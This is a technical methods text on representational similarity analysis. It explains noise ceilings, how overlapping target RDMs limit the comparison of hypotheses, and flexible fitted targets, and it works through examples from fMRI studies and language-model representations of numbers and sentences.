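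Eroğlu and Urgen (2025), in *Top-down modulation of visual action perception*, report a binary target that reached the noise ceiling. They showed 27 people eight videos of a woman or a man pushing a person or an object with a hand or a foot. In separate blocks, the participants judged who was acting, which limb they used or what they pushed, giving 24 combinations of video and task. The target set the distance to 0 for pairs of conditions with the same task and 1 for all other pairs. It was the only target with a significant correlation in any region.

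| Region | Task target (Kendall's tau) | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Left superior temporal | 0.204 | 0.212–0.278 |
| Right superior temporal | 0.317 | 0.364–0.416 |
| Left parietal | 0.347 | 0.429–0.469 |
| Right parietal | 0.312 | 0.382–0.426 |
| Left premotor | 0.287 | 0.302–0.365 |
| Right premotor | 0.241 | 0.227–0.307 |

The target reached the ceiling only in right premotor cortex, where its score was the second lowest of the six. The ceiling there was also the second lowest, so the target had less to explain. The target scored highest in left parietal cortex but may have been unable to reach the ceiling there. If the study used tau-a, as the toolbox of Nili and colleagues does, the target's ties limit its score to 0.425, just under the ceiling's lower bound of 0.429.

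The study's own results also show that the task target does not fully describe the geometry in right premotor cortex. While participants were judging what the actor pushed, a classifier could decode from activity in this region whether it was a person or an object. The task target assigns the same dissimilarity to every pair of the eight videos within a task. If these ties are meant to predict equal distances, the classifier result contradicts the target, and if they are meant as no prediction, the target is incomplete. The RDMs were too noisy for the noise ceiling to reveal either problem.

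A ceiling also reflects anything else the participants share, such as the order of the experiment. Eroğlu and Urgen recorded each task in its own blocks, so slow drift in the scanner's signal could make conditions with the same task look alike in every participant. That would raise both the target's score and the ceiling.

Tan and Deng measured an effect of this kind. Their participants saw the scenes in two blocks, and each scene was in the same block for everyone. Before correction, a target that encoded only which block each scene was in scored 0.22, or 78% of the lower bound. After they subtracted each block's average pattern, the target scored −0.01 and the lower bound fell from 0.281 to 0.193, so almost a third of the original ceiling had come from the schedule.

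### The correction to the 2014 study

When Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 computational representations with inferior temporal cortex, none of the deep network's layers reached the human noise ceiling. They then trained three linear classifiers on the network's features to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. They fitted a weight to each layer and each classifier so that the combined RDM matched the human one as closely as possible. This combination reached the ceiling on images that they had not used to fit the weights, and they concluded that it "fully explained" their data.

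Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte later published a correction with Katherine Storrs, *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* (Storrs et al., 2020). They explain that the original study had averaged the human data across participants before the analysis, to make them comparable with the monkey data. But the noise ceilings reflected the variability between individual participants, so they did not apply to scores against the average.

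In the example with 12 subjects, averaging removes much of the noise, so the true target correlates with the group-average RDM at 0.45/0.52, or 0.87, compared with 0.45 for individual subjects. A mediocre target that correlates with the true geometry at 0.6 would score an average of 0.27 against individuals, well below the ceiling of 0.38 to 0.52. It would score 0.52 against the group average, so a researcher who compared that score with the ceiling for individuals would think the target could not be improved.

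With a suitable ceiling, the best combination no longer reached the lower bound, though it was not significantly below it. Storrs and colleagues therefore say that "fully explains" appears overstated, but that the paper's other claims are unaffected. Failing to reject the combination is much weaker than showing that it explains everything, since a noisy enough comparison would fail to reject almost any target.

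### Ceilings for fitted targets

Storrs and colleagues also had to work out a ceiling for a target with fitted weights. If a researcher fits the weights and scores the target on the same distances, the weights can adapt to the noise in those subjects. In the extreme case, a target with a separate free value for every distance could copy the group-average RDM and reach the upper bound without expressing any hypothesis. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the upper bound as the score of such a target on the data used to fit it, and the lower bound as its score on a new subject.

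Cross-validation over stimuli prevents this by scoring the target only on stimuli not used in fitting, but it also changes which distances count. With 40 stimuli in five groups, each test group has eight stimuli and 28 distances. Together, the groups use 140 of the 780 distances, because distances between stimuli in different groups are never scored. A noise ceiling computed from all 780 is therefore not the ceiling for the cross-validated score.

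This mismatch can put even the true target below the noise ceiling. Suppose the held-out stimuli are similar to one another, so that their true distances have half the usual variance while the noise stays the same. The correlation between subjects then falls from 0.2 to 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the true target scores 0.33, below the lower bound of 0.38 computed from all the distances. The ceiling computed from the held-out distances runs from 0.25 to 0.43, which includes the true target's score. The software that accompanies *Statistical inference on representational geometries* therefore restricts the ceiling to the test stimuli.

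### One network has no measurement noise

A single trained network's activations are noiseless, so the ceiling for its RDM is 1, or the highest score that the target's ties allow. If a target scores only 0.6, the network arranges the stimuli in some way that the target omits or gets wrong. This doesn't necessarily refute the hypothesis, because a network can encode the days of the week in a ring while also encoding other information about the sentences. The researcher can look for the remaining structure without collecting better data.

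A single network is enough if the claim is only about that network, such as how a particular chatbot represents dates. Claims are often broader, and may concern all networks trained in a certain way or a concept regardless of the wording around it. The researcher can then vary whatever the claim covers, compute an RDM for each variant, and use these RDMs in the formulas in place of the subjects' RDMs.

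### Random seeds as subjects

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a network's training starts. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image-recognition network called All-CNN-C that differed only in the seed. All ten classified 84.4 to 85.9% of images correctly. Their RDMs for 1,000 images were very similar in the first layer but became less similar in deeper layers, and in the last layer the RDMs of two copies shared only 44% of their variance on average. Mehrer and colleagues conclude that researchers should study networks in groups, as they do experimental participants.

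They report shared variance and not a noise ceiling, but one follows from the other. Shared variance is the squared correlation, so its square root is approximately r. For ten networks, the formulas then give these bounds:

| RDM | Shared variance | r | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C, last layer, single images | 44% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| All-CNN-C, last layer, category averages | 88% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
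| AlexNet, layer fc6, single images | 62% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A target for the distances between single images in All-CNN-C can't have an average correlation above about 0.84 with the ten networks, while a target for the distances between the ten categories can reach 0.97. The networks are similar in where they place cats relative to trucks, but differ in how they arrange individual cats. Using Euclidean instead of correlation distance raises the shared variance for single images in the last layer from 44% to 74%.

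A seed ceiling measures how far the architecture and training data determine a network's geometry, regardless of its starting weights. The rest of the geometry differs from one network to the next. These differences are real, unlike scanner noise, because the researcher has measured each network's geometry exactly. A target can therefore score 0.95 on one network and still describe the group poorly. Researchers usually can't estimate this ceiling for large language models, because few can afford to train one ten times.

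### Paraphrases and new stimuli as subjects

Changing the prompt takes much less compute. A researcher who studies the days of the week can put the seven names into ten differently worded sentences and compute a 7 × 7 RDM for each wording. If each pair of RDMs correlates at 0.8, the noise ceiling's lower and upper bounds are 0.88 and 0.91. These bounds apply to the geometry that survives a change of wording, which is what claims about "the network's representation of weekdays" usually concern. The researcher can narrow the gap between the bounds as much as they like by adding sentences, which takes little extra compute.

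As with the street scenes, the ceiling includes whatever the variants share. All ten sentences use the same seven day names, so if the network places "Tuesday" near "Thursday" because of their spelling, that similarity will appear in every RDM. Sentences by one author may also share a structure, such as always ending with the day.

The variants must also pose the same question. Tiblias and colleagues found that dates formed a circle when the prompt asked who came first and separate clusters when it asked about seasons. Suppose a researcher mixes five paraphrases of each of these two questions, and the RDMs correlate at 0.8 within a question but only at 0.3 between questions. The average correlation is 0.52, and the upper bound drops to 0.75. The network then looks unreliable even though it has a reliable geometry for each question.

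Tan and Deng use a check that would detect this. Their participants saw each scene before each of nine ratings, such as safety or beauty, and they tested whether the upcoming rating changed the brain's geometry. They split the participants into halves and correlated the halves' RDMs, both for the same rating and for different ratings. They then divided each correlation between two ratings by the geometric mean of the two same-rating correlations. A ratio clearly below 1 would mean that the geometry depends on the rating. The ratio was 1.06, so they found no such effect. For the mixed weekday prompts, it would be 0.3/0.8, or 0.38.

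Sets of new stimuli can also stand in for subjects, provided each row of the RDM represents a concept. A researcher could use ten sets of pictures, each with a different dog, cat, hammer and saw, and compute a 4 × 4 RDM for each set. The ceiling then reflects how the network represents dogs in general, rather than the breed or background in one photograph. This doesn't work if each row represents a single photograph, because the rows of two sets no longer match. In that case, resampling the photographs shows how much a target's score depends on which ones were chosen, but not how high the score could go.

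### Ceilings for comparisons between networks and brains

When a network supplies the target RDM for a brain region, researchers disagree about whether its seed should count. Tan and Deng treat the network's RDM as free of noise, since it is a fixed function of the images. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, had argued earlier that what a network learns varies with its seed, and that a brain-only ceiling ignores this. They propose a ceiling that includes both sources of variation:

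√(rₓₓ × rᵧᵧ)

Here rₓₓ is the correlation between networks with different seeds, and rᵧᵧ is the correlation between repeated brain measurements or between subjects. The formula was tested on matched dimensions of simulated representations, but the same reasoning applies to RDMs. If the correlation is 0.67 between seeds of All-CNN-C and 0.2 between subjects, the ceiling for one network and one subject is 0.37, compared with 0.45 if variation between seeds is ignored.

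Both positions are reasonable, but for different claims. If the hypothesis is that the brain region works like this particular trained network, the seed is part of the hypothesis and the ceiling is 0.45. If the hypothesis is that training on object recognition produces brain-like geometry, an unlucky seed can lower the score even if the hypothesis is true, so 0.37 is the fairer ceiling. Averaging the RDMs of several seeds before the comparison would bring the two ceilings closer together.

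Recent work still tends to compute noise ceilings over people only. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people's fMRI responses to 906 photographs with language models' representations of captions for the same photographs. It divided the RSA scores by the noise ceiling to make brain regions easier to compare. It did not adjust for noise in a separate analysis that predicted the activity of single voxels, because doing so can confuse the quality of the data with the size of the effect. The same concern applies to RSA scores, so they are worth reporting both with and without the division.

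The captions for each photograph came from six sources, one human and five automatic, so they amount to six paraphrases. Correlating the six caption RDMs within one language model would show how much of the model's geometry depends on the photograph and how much on the wording. However, some captions were three times as long as others and described more of the picture, so a low correlation could reflect differences in content as well as phrasing.

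## When rival targets predict similar distances

Whether the data can separate two rival targets depends on how similar the targets are. If they predict nearly the same distances, both will score well or both will score badly, and the better one will lead by a small margin even in clean data. A noise ceiling doesn't reveal this problem, because it shows only how much a target's score could still improve.

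### How overlap limits the scores

Let D be the measured RDM and let G and B be two targets. Once a researcher knows how well D correlates with G and how well G correlates with B, the score r(D,B) must lie in the range

r(D,G) × r(G,B) ± √[(1 − r(D,G)²)(1 − r(G,B)²)]

The formula comes from geometry. In the standard form used for the noise ceiling, each list of distances is a vector of length 1, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°. If D is 26° from G and G is 26° from B, D can be anywhere from 0° to 52° from B, so the correlation between D and B can be anything from 0.62 to 1. The same limits hold for Spearman's correlation, tau-b and cosine similarity, which are also cosines.

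If G is exactly right, then without noise B scores r(G,B) and G leads by 1 − r(G,B). Noise shrinks this lead by the same factor as the scores. In the earlier example with 12 subjects, the true target averages 0.45, and a rival that correlates with it at 0.9 averages 0.40. A researcher can calculate r(G,B) before recording anything, because it depends only on the hypotheses and the stimuli.

### A toy language with two targets

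Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how a network comes to represent similarities in meaning when its training labels contain none. The language of colours and shapes described earlier is the simplest of three they used. It has two colours (red and blue) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), and each of its 800 inputs also contains a unique identification number. The training labels don't indicate that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

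The table compares one input with inputs from all eight labels. The semantic target counts shared attributes, and the collapsed target records only whether the labels match.

| Relation to the other input | Number of labels | Semantic target | Collapsed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour and shape | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same colour only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Same shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing in common | 3 | 0 | 0 |

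The semantic target has a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 7/16, and the collapsed target has a mean of 1/8 and a variance of 7/64. Their covariance is 5/32, so their correlation is (5/32)/(7/32) = 5/7, or 0.71. (This covers every entry of the matrix. Leaving out the diagonal changes the result by less than 0.002.)

A perfectly semantic network therefore scores 0.71 on the collapsed target, and a fully collapsed network scores the same on the semantic target. If a measured RDM scores 0.9 on the semantic target, then by the formula, its score on the collapsed target can be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. However, scores below about 0.53 would need similarities that no set of points can have. A network could reach that minimum by making the squared distance between the two colours about three times the squared distance between any two shapes.

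Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 8 layers and 4 to 64 units per layer for 10,000 passes through the data. Early in training, some networks had a Pearson correlation close to 1 with the semantic target. At that level the overlap is much less of a problem, since a semantic score of 0.98 limits the collapsed score to between 0.56 and 0.84. The largest networks reached the highest semantic scores and then, as those scores fell, collapsed the furthest. A lack of units therefore can't explain the semantic phase, but it does prevent networks with four or six units per layer from collapsing completely, because eight equidistant points need seven dimensions.

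Same-label pairs have the highest value in both targets, so a network that only clustered inputs by label would still correlate somewhat with the semantic target. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues removed all same-label pairs and recomputed the correlation. The collapsed target is 0 for all remaining pairs, so it cannot explain any correlation across them. In all three of their languages, the semantic correlation on these pairs still rose early and fell later. They also compared average similarities and found the same pattern, with different-label inputs more alike early in training if they shared an attribute than if they shared none.

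This check shows that some similarity between labels exists, but not that it involves both attributes. A network that encoded colour and ignored shape would score 0.75 on the remaining pairs. On the full matrix it would score 0.76, so the networks' scores close to 1 show that they encoded both attributes.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this sequence. They analyse a simpler network that adds up a vector for each part of the input and scales the total to length 1. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, the first training step moves the representations towards the semantic geometry, but that the lowest possible error requires the collapsed geometry.

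In the second language, the missing object of each sentence depends on the classes of the subject and the verb. There are ten classes of each, which gives 100 combinations. With more classes, inputs that share both become rarer, so the two targets overlap less. If all combinations were equally common, the correlation would be √(2/11), or 0.43. But some verb classes are much more common than others, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the collapsed target with a version that accounts for unequal label frequencies. The semantic score again rose early and then fell, and it peaked higher in wider networks. Some similarity between labels remained at the end of training.

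In the third language, brackets mark each sentence's tree structure, and a word's position in the tree determines whether it fixes the category of the next word. The wide networks changed in the same way as before, though less completely. Networks with 8 or 16 units per layer kept much of their semantic geometry to the end. Eight units are too few to make this language's 16 labels equidistant, which requires 15 dimensions.

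### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Overlap is harder to deal with in a trained language model, where nobody has designed the inputs. Numbers are a well-studied example. In numerical value, 199 is closer to 200 than 100 is, but as a string of digits 100 is closer, because it becomes 200 with one substitution while 199 needs three. But numbers of similar size often begin with the same digits, like 781 and 785, so the two kinds of distance are correlated overall.

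Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two targets. One was edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The other was a numerical distance,

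1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

which equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero.

They also trained two linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's units, on activations in Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained to output the numerical distance between two numbers and the other to output the edit distance. Across 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500, the two distances correlate at 0.27. The numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The correlation between the two distances would by itself produce an edit-distance score of about 0.24 (0.917 × 0.266, using the unrounded correlations), so it doesn't fully explain the 0.39.

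### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how D and B are related after a straight-line fit on G has been subtracted from both:

r(D,B | G) = [r(D,B) − r(D,G) × r(G,B)] / √[(1 − r(D,G)²)(1 − r(G,B)²)]

The numerator is the part of B's score that exceeds what the overlap predicts. The denominator is half the width of the range in the earlier formula. A partial correlation therefore gives the position of B's score within the possible range, with 0 in the middle and −1 and 1 at the ends. For the numerical probe it is

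(0.393 − 0.917 × 0.266) / √[(1 − 0.917²)(1 − 0.266²)] = 0.149/0.385 = 0.39

The partial correlation matches the ordinary correlation of 0.39 by coincidence. Numerical distance explains 84% of the variance in the probe's output, and edit distance explains about 15% of the remaining 16%, or 2.4% of the total. The probe's output contains some information about the digits, as Marjieh and colleagues conclude, but less than a reader might assume from a partial correlation of 0.39.

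A more serious problem is that partial correlation removes only a straight-line relationship. In a perfectly semantic version of the colour-and-shape network, the squared distances are in the ratio 0, 1 and 2 for inputs that differ in no, one or two attributes. Ordinary Euclidean distances are in the ratio 0, 1 and 1.41. These score 0.95 on the semantic target and 0.90 on the collapsed one, but their partial correlation with the collapsed target, after controlling for the semantic target, is exactly 1, even though the network has not collapsed. The semantic target has only three levels, so the collapsed target can account for any bend in the line through them. Ranking the distances first solves the problem in this example, because the measured distances and the semantic target then have identical ranks.

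Partial correlation also assumes that the researcher has measured the control target accurately. Suppose a network encodes only visual similarity, and a conceptual target correlates with visual similarity at 0.5. The researcher controls for visual similarity using people's ratings, which correlate with it at 0.9 and whose noise is unrelated to the conceptual target. The partial correlation between the network and the conceptual target is then 0.24. With enough stimuli this would be highly significant, even though the network encodes nothing conceptual beyond what correlates with visual similarity.

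### Regression and variance partitioning

With more than two targets, researchers usually fit the measured distances with a weighted sum of several RDMs. Squared distances suit this best because they add across perpendicular features. Overlap between targets makes the fitted weights less certain. A correlation of ρ between two targets multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.08 for the two number targets, 2.04 for the two targets in the colour-and-shape language, and more than 10 for targets correlated at 0.95.

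Variance partitioning uses the same regressions to measure how much of the variance each target explains. B's unique share is the variance G and B explain together minus the variance G explains alone. The shared part is the variance either target could explain. For the similarity ratings in Marjieh and colleagues' study, the two targets together explained 72.6% of the variance on average, numerical distance alone explained about 60.8%, and edit distance alone about 21.4%. The unique shares are therefore 51.2% for numerical distance and 11.8% for edit distance, and the remaining 9.6% is shared.

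They then repeated the experiment with each number written inside int() or str(), which in programming languages such as Python mark a value as a whole number or as text. Applying the same subtraction to their averages gives these shares:

| Context | Numerical only | Edit distance only | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
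| str() | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The context moves the unique shares in the expected directions but hardly changes the shared part. This is good evidence that the ratings combine two kinds of similarity. If they reflected a single kind that happened to resemble both targets, there would be no obvious reason for the unique shares to shift in this way.

Variance partitioning cannot assign the shared part to either target. If a geometry in the colour-and-shape language were perfectly semantic, the semantic target's unique share would be 49%, the collapsed target's would be zero, and the remaining 51% would be shared. Someone who looked only at unique shares would conclude that the semantic target explains about half of this geometry, when it explains all of it.

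The correlation between two targets also shows how much variance the weaker one would explain if the stronger one were exactly right. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models space numbers evenly or logarithmically, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic target explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the linear target explained 14 to 32%. The two targets correlate at 0.60 over the 325 pairs of these numbers, so the linear target would explain 35% of the variance in a perfectly logarithmic geometry. Its actual share is lower, so there is no need to assume that the model also has an evenly spaced number line.

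Cacioli also checked whether the logarithmic result came from the number of digits, and put the unique contribution of log-magnitude at 55 to 63%, compared with 8 to 15% for digit count. However, digit count is a weak control for string similarity, because 100, 199 and 200 all have three digits. Cacioli cautions that any smooth compression of the number line would produce similar correlations, so the targets overlap here too.

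A target's unique share depends on what else is in the analysis. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) scanned 102 adults who were learning an artificial language. They trained one small network to predict the next word of that language, another to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a third to do both. They then regressed the brain RDMs on the networks' RDMs and on control RDMs for an untrained network, text length and experimental block. The prediction network had the largest unique share.

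However, the comparison of unique shares favoured the prediction network because its RDM overlapped least with the others. In the second layer, the combined network's RDM correlated at 0.54 with the judgment network's and at 0.27 with the prediction network's, while the prediction and judgment networks' RDMs correlated at 0.08. With these overlaps, even if all three RDMs correlated equally with the brain, the prediction network's unique share would be 1.7 times the judgment network's and about 7 times the combined network's. (This calculation leaves out the control RDMs.) Other evidence does support the prediction network. When Yang and colleagues retrained the networks from ten random seeds, its brain maps correlated with one another at about 0.86 on average, compared with about 0.12 for the judgment network. A researcher could make the comparison of shares fairer by repeating the partition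 without the combined network.

### Choosing stimuli that separate the targets

Statistical controls cannot make up for stimuli that fail to distinguish the targets. If every animal in a set is bulkier than every tool, no analysis can show whether the network would place a mouse near the larger animals or near the tools of similar size. A better solution is to choose stimuli for which the targets predict different distances.

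Researchers usually separate two features by crossing them, for example by including small and large animals and small and large tools. Crossing makes category and size independent across the stimuli, but not necessarily across the pairs of stimuli that RSA analyzes. With one picture of each kind, binary targets for category and for size correlate at −0.5, because no two pictures match on both. With ten pictures of each kind, many pairs match on both, and the correlation is only −0.03. The correlation between the target RDMs is therefore worth checking.

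In natural categories, things that look alike are usually conceptually alike too. Martin and colleagues point out that a horse resembles a donkey more than a dolphin in both respects, so a brain region that places the horse near the donkey could be encoding either. They avoid this problem with a set of 40 objects that includes a hairdryer, which looks like a gun but is conceptually closer to a comb. The design also let them see an effect of the task. Lateral occipital cortex matched the visual target when people judged how objects look, but not when they judged conceptual properties (a Kendall correlation of 0.006).

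Some features cannot be varied freely because they are tied to others. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how the language model Qwen2.5-Math represents the numbers from 1 to 9. The direction separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to the direction of magnitude, at 88.8°, but the direction separating primes from composites was at only 68.8°. Hu and colleagues connect this to the fact that composites become more common among larger numbers. The choice of numbers could by itself produce much of this departure from 90°. Odd and even numbers up to 9 both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so comparing the average prime with the average composite also compares smaller numbers with larger ones. Comparing only 3 and 7 with 4 and 6 would remove this difference in size but leave just four numbers.

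For numbers and strings, researchers have found several ways to pull the targets apart:

- Marjieh and colleagues wrote the same quantities in base 4, which changes the digits but not the magnitudes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the variance that edit distance explained alone rose from 11% to 37%, and the variance that numerical distance explained alone fell from 78% to 34%. However, models see little base-4 text, so they may have fallen back on comparing digits because they could not work out the values.
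- *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares how single units respond to a digit string such as "17" and to the word "seventeen". Some units kept a similar response curve in both formats, so they must encode more than the token itself. The match was only partial, and it was weaker in the Qwen models.
- Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, used decimals in a study of 24 models that turn text into vectors. Two of the most widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". For most of the 24, similarity between measurements followed the characters or tokens more closely than the quantities.

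Stimuli separate two targets most efficiently when the targets make opposite predictions about them. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to imagine that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and could choose between 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, which is numerically closer, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 37% of such questions with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers, while GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1% of either. These questions test a model's choices rather than its geometry, but the same triplets would work in RSA. A researcher could count how often the activations for a number like 785 are closer to those for 791 than to those for 685, without adjusting for overlap between the targets.

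Stimuli chosen this way separate only the targets the researcher thought of, and a third feature may still vary with one of those targets. They are also unusual by design, so the balance between two kinds of similarity may differ for ordinary inputs.

### Counterfactual RSA

A researcher can also keep ordinary stimuli and change one property at a time. Wu and Khosla do this in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) to find out why the RDMs of different language models agree. Two models might place the same sentences close together either because the sentences share words or because their meanings are related, and in ordinary text these two explanations predict similar distances.

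Their method, counterfactual RSA, leaves the sentences for model A unchanged and computes its RDM as usual. For model B, it measures the distance from each original sentence i to the altered version of each other sentence j:

Dᵢⱼ = d(f(xᵢ), f(g(xⱼ)))

where f gives model B's activations and g is the alteration. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two tables, leaving out the diagonal. If it falls well below the ordinary RSA score, the agreement depended on something that the alteration changed.

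Wu and Khosla applied four kinds of alteration, with 750 sentence pairs for each, to a pool of 16 models.

| Property | What the alteration does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Rearranges a clause inside the sentence | "which athlete the team had recruited" becomes "which team the athlete had joined" |
| Event roles | Swaps who acts and who is acted on | The president advises the doctor, or the doctor advises the president |
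| Logical scope | Adds or removes a negation | "Nobody" rides a bicycle on one wheel, or "a person" does |
| Discourse | Reverses the order of two sentences | A ball rolls away after a boy kicks it, or before |

Changing logical scope lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. The other three alterations made almost no difference. Wu and Khosla conclude that for those sentences, agreement between models depends largely on shared words.

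The large drop after the alteration to logical scope could partly reflect a change of vocabulary, because that alteration also replaces "nobody" with "a person", while swapping the president and the doctor keeps every word. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that an alteration may change several properties at once. But they also report that the drop was smallest in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network, which suggests that vocabulary is not the whole explanation.

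The small effects are also hard to interpret. Swapping the president and the doctor probably does little to the distance between that sentence and one about a bicycle, even in a model that represents the roles perfectly. The distance between a sentence and its own altered version would show the change most directly, but it lies on the diagonal, which the method leaves out. Researchers testing whether a model encodes event roles should therefore examine that distance as well.

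A second experiment separated the effects of wording and meaning more clearly. The ordinary RSA score for a new set of sentences was 0.47. It fell to 0.44 when one of the two models received paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording, and to 0.22 when that model received the original words in random order. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences scored higher than paraphrases, so early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

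### Giving more weight to nearby stimuli

Two targets often predict similar large distances and differ only in the small ones. Any reasonable target for sentences will place a recipe far from a football report, and pairs like this dominate an ordinary RSA score. Wu and Khosla's other method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, ranks all the distances as usual but gives more weight to pairs of stimuli that lie close together. In one version, a pair counts only if one stimulus is among the k nearest neighbours of the other in either model. In a graded version, the weight decreases smoothly with distance.

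On web text, the correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 within neighbourhoods containing 0.5% of the sentences and about 0.31 within neighbourhoods containing 20%. The models agree much more on which topics are far apart than on the order of similar sentences.

The figure of 0.10 understates the local agreement because the selection of pairs lowers the baseline. If two RDMs were unrelated, nearly every selected pair would be close in one model and at a random distance in the other. For very small neighbourhoods, this gives a correlation of about −0.6 instead of 0. The graded version avoids this problem because its weight is the product of one factor for each model, so unrelated RDMs still score 0 on average. It also showed lower agreement among nearby sentences, so the main finding stands. Part of the difference may still come from the narrower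 range of distances among nearby pairs, which tends to lower any correlation.

The same weights could help separate two written targets that differ mainly in their small distances. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five classes to show that an ordinary RSA score can miss such differences. Two representations had the same class centres, but the points within each class had swapped places. The ordinary RSA score between the representations was 0.93, while the score for nearest neighbours was −0.16.

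## Fitted targets and tests between targets

Even with well-chosen stimuli, a hypothesis that names the right features can fit worse than one that omits a feature, if the researcher guesses the weights wrong. Suppose a network encodes the category and size of pictured objects on perpendicular axes, and the step from animal to tool is three times as long as the step from small to large. The researcher uses ten pictures of each of the four combinations. A target that weights both features equally has a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the true squared distances, while a target that leaves out size scores 0.99. With these stimuli, the equal-weight target has the lower correlation whenever the shorter step is less than about 64% of the longer one.

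The researcher can avoid this by fitting the weights to the data. But a target with adjustable parts can also fit noise, so it needs a stricter test than a fixed one.

### Three kinds of flexible target

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes three kinds of flexible target. The days of the week can illustrate all of them.

| Kind | What the researcher fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
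| Selection | Which RDM from a list | Seven lines, one for each day on which the week could start |
| Interpolation | A position between neighbouring RDMs in an ordered list | A series of RDMs from the single ring to the equidistant arrangement |
| Weighted | A weight of zero or more for each RDM | One weight for each of the three circles |

A selection target suits a hypothesis with a few distinct versions. An interpolation target suits one unknown quantity that varies continuously, and a weighted target suits several features of unknown importance.

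Weighted targets normally use squared distances, because these add across perpendicular features. For the four pictures, the measured squared distances run from 4 for dog–cat to 81 for dog–hammer. The least-squares fit is 32.4 times the category RDM plus 5.6 times the squared bulk RDM. The square root of the ratio of these weights is 2.4, so the fitted step between categories is 2.4 times as long as one step in bulk, not far from the earlier guess of 2.

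The weights must not be negative if each RDM stands for a real feature. Stretching or shrinking a feature's axis can change how much the feature adds to the distance between two stimuli, but that amount can't fall below zero.

A flexible target helps only if its range of options includes something close to the truth. Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from the layers of an image-recognition network and treated the way each voxel averages over nearby units as unknown. Fixed targets based on wrong assumptions about this averaging sometimes systematically favoured the wrong layer, and so did a selection target that covered several voxel sizes but left out averaging across the network's features.

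### Turning "binary or graded?" into a number

A researcher who is unsure whether a representation is binary or graded can fit a mixture:

(1 − λ) × binary + λ × graded

The mixed target equals the binary target at λ = 0 and the graded target at λ = 1. The value of λ depends on the units of the two RDMs, so it helps to divide each RDM by its mean first. After this scaling, if both RDMs contain squared distances, λ is the graded part's share of the mean squared distance.

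For the four pictures, with category as the binary target and bulk as the graded one, the weights above give λ = 0.46. A simple way to estimate the uncertainty is the jackknife, which leaves out one stimulus at a time and refits. Leaving out the dog, cat, hammer and saw in turn gives values of 0.63, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.26. For n stimuli, the standard error is

√[(n − 1)/n × Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)²]

where λᵢ is the estimate without stimulus i and λ̄ is the average of these estimates. Here it is 0.27, so two standard errors on each side of 0.46 cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The estimate of 0.46 looks like evidence for a mixture, but four pictures can't rule out that the geometry is almost entirely binary or almost entirely graded.

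With more stimuli, the interval might exclude both ends, and the researcher could then reject both pure hypotheses. Two problems remain. The first is that λ also absorbs any distortion in the distances. For example, if the researcher forgets to square the distances in the perfectly semantic colour-and-shape network, a mixture of the collapsed and semantic targets fits them exactly with λ = 0.50, which wrongly suggests that the network has half collapsed.

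The other problem is that the estimate of λ is biased at the ends of its range. If the true λ is 0, noise can push the estimate up, but the constraint stops it from going below 0, so the estimate is above 0 on average. A small positive λ is therefore weak evidence for a graded component. A better test is whether the mixture predicts new distances more accurately than the binary target alone.

### Cross-validation over stimuli

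The more weights a researcher fits, the more closely a target can follow the noise. Suppose the 45 distances among ten stimuli are independent random numbers, and the researcher fits them with ten feature RDMs by ordinary regression. On average, the fit will explain 10/44 of the variance, or 23%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. A fixed target's correlation with such data would average zero.

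Cross-validation over stimuli removes this advantage, because the researcher scores each group of stimuli with weights fitted on the other groups and then averages the scores.

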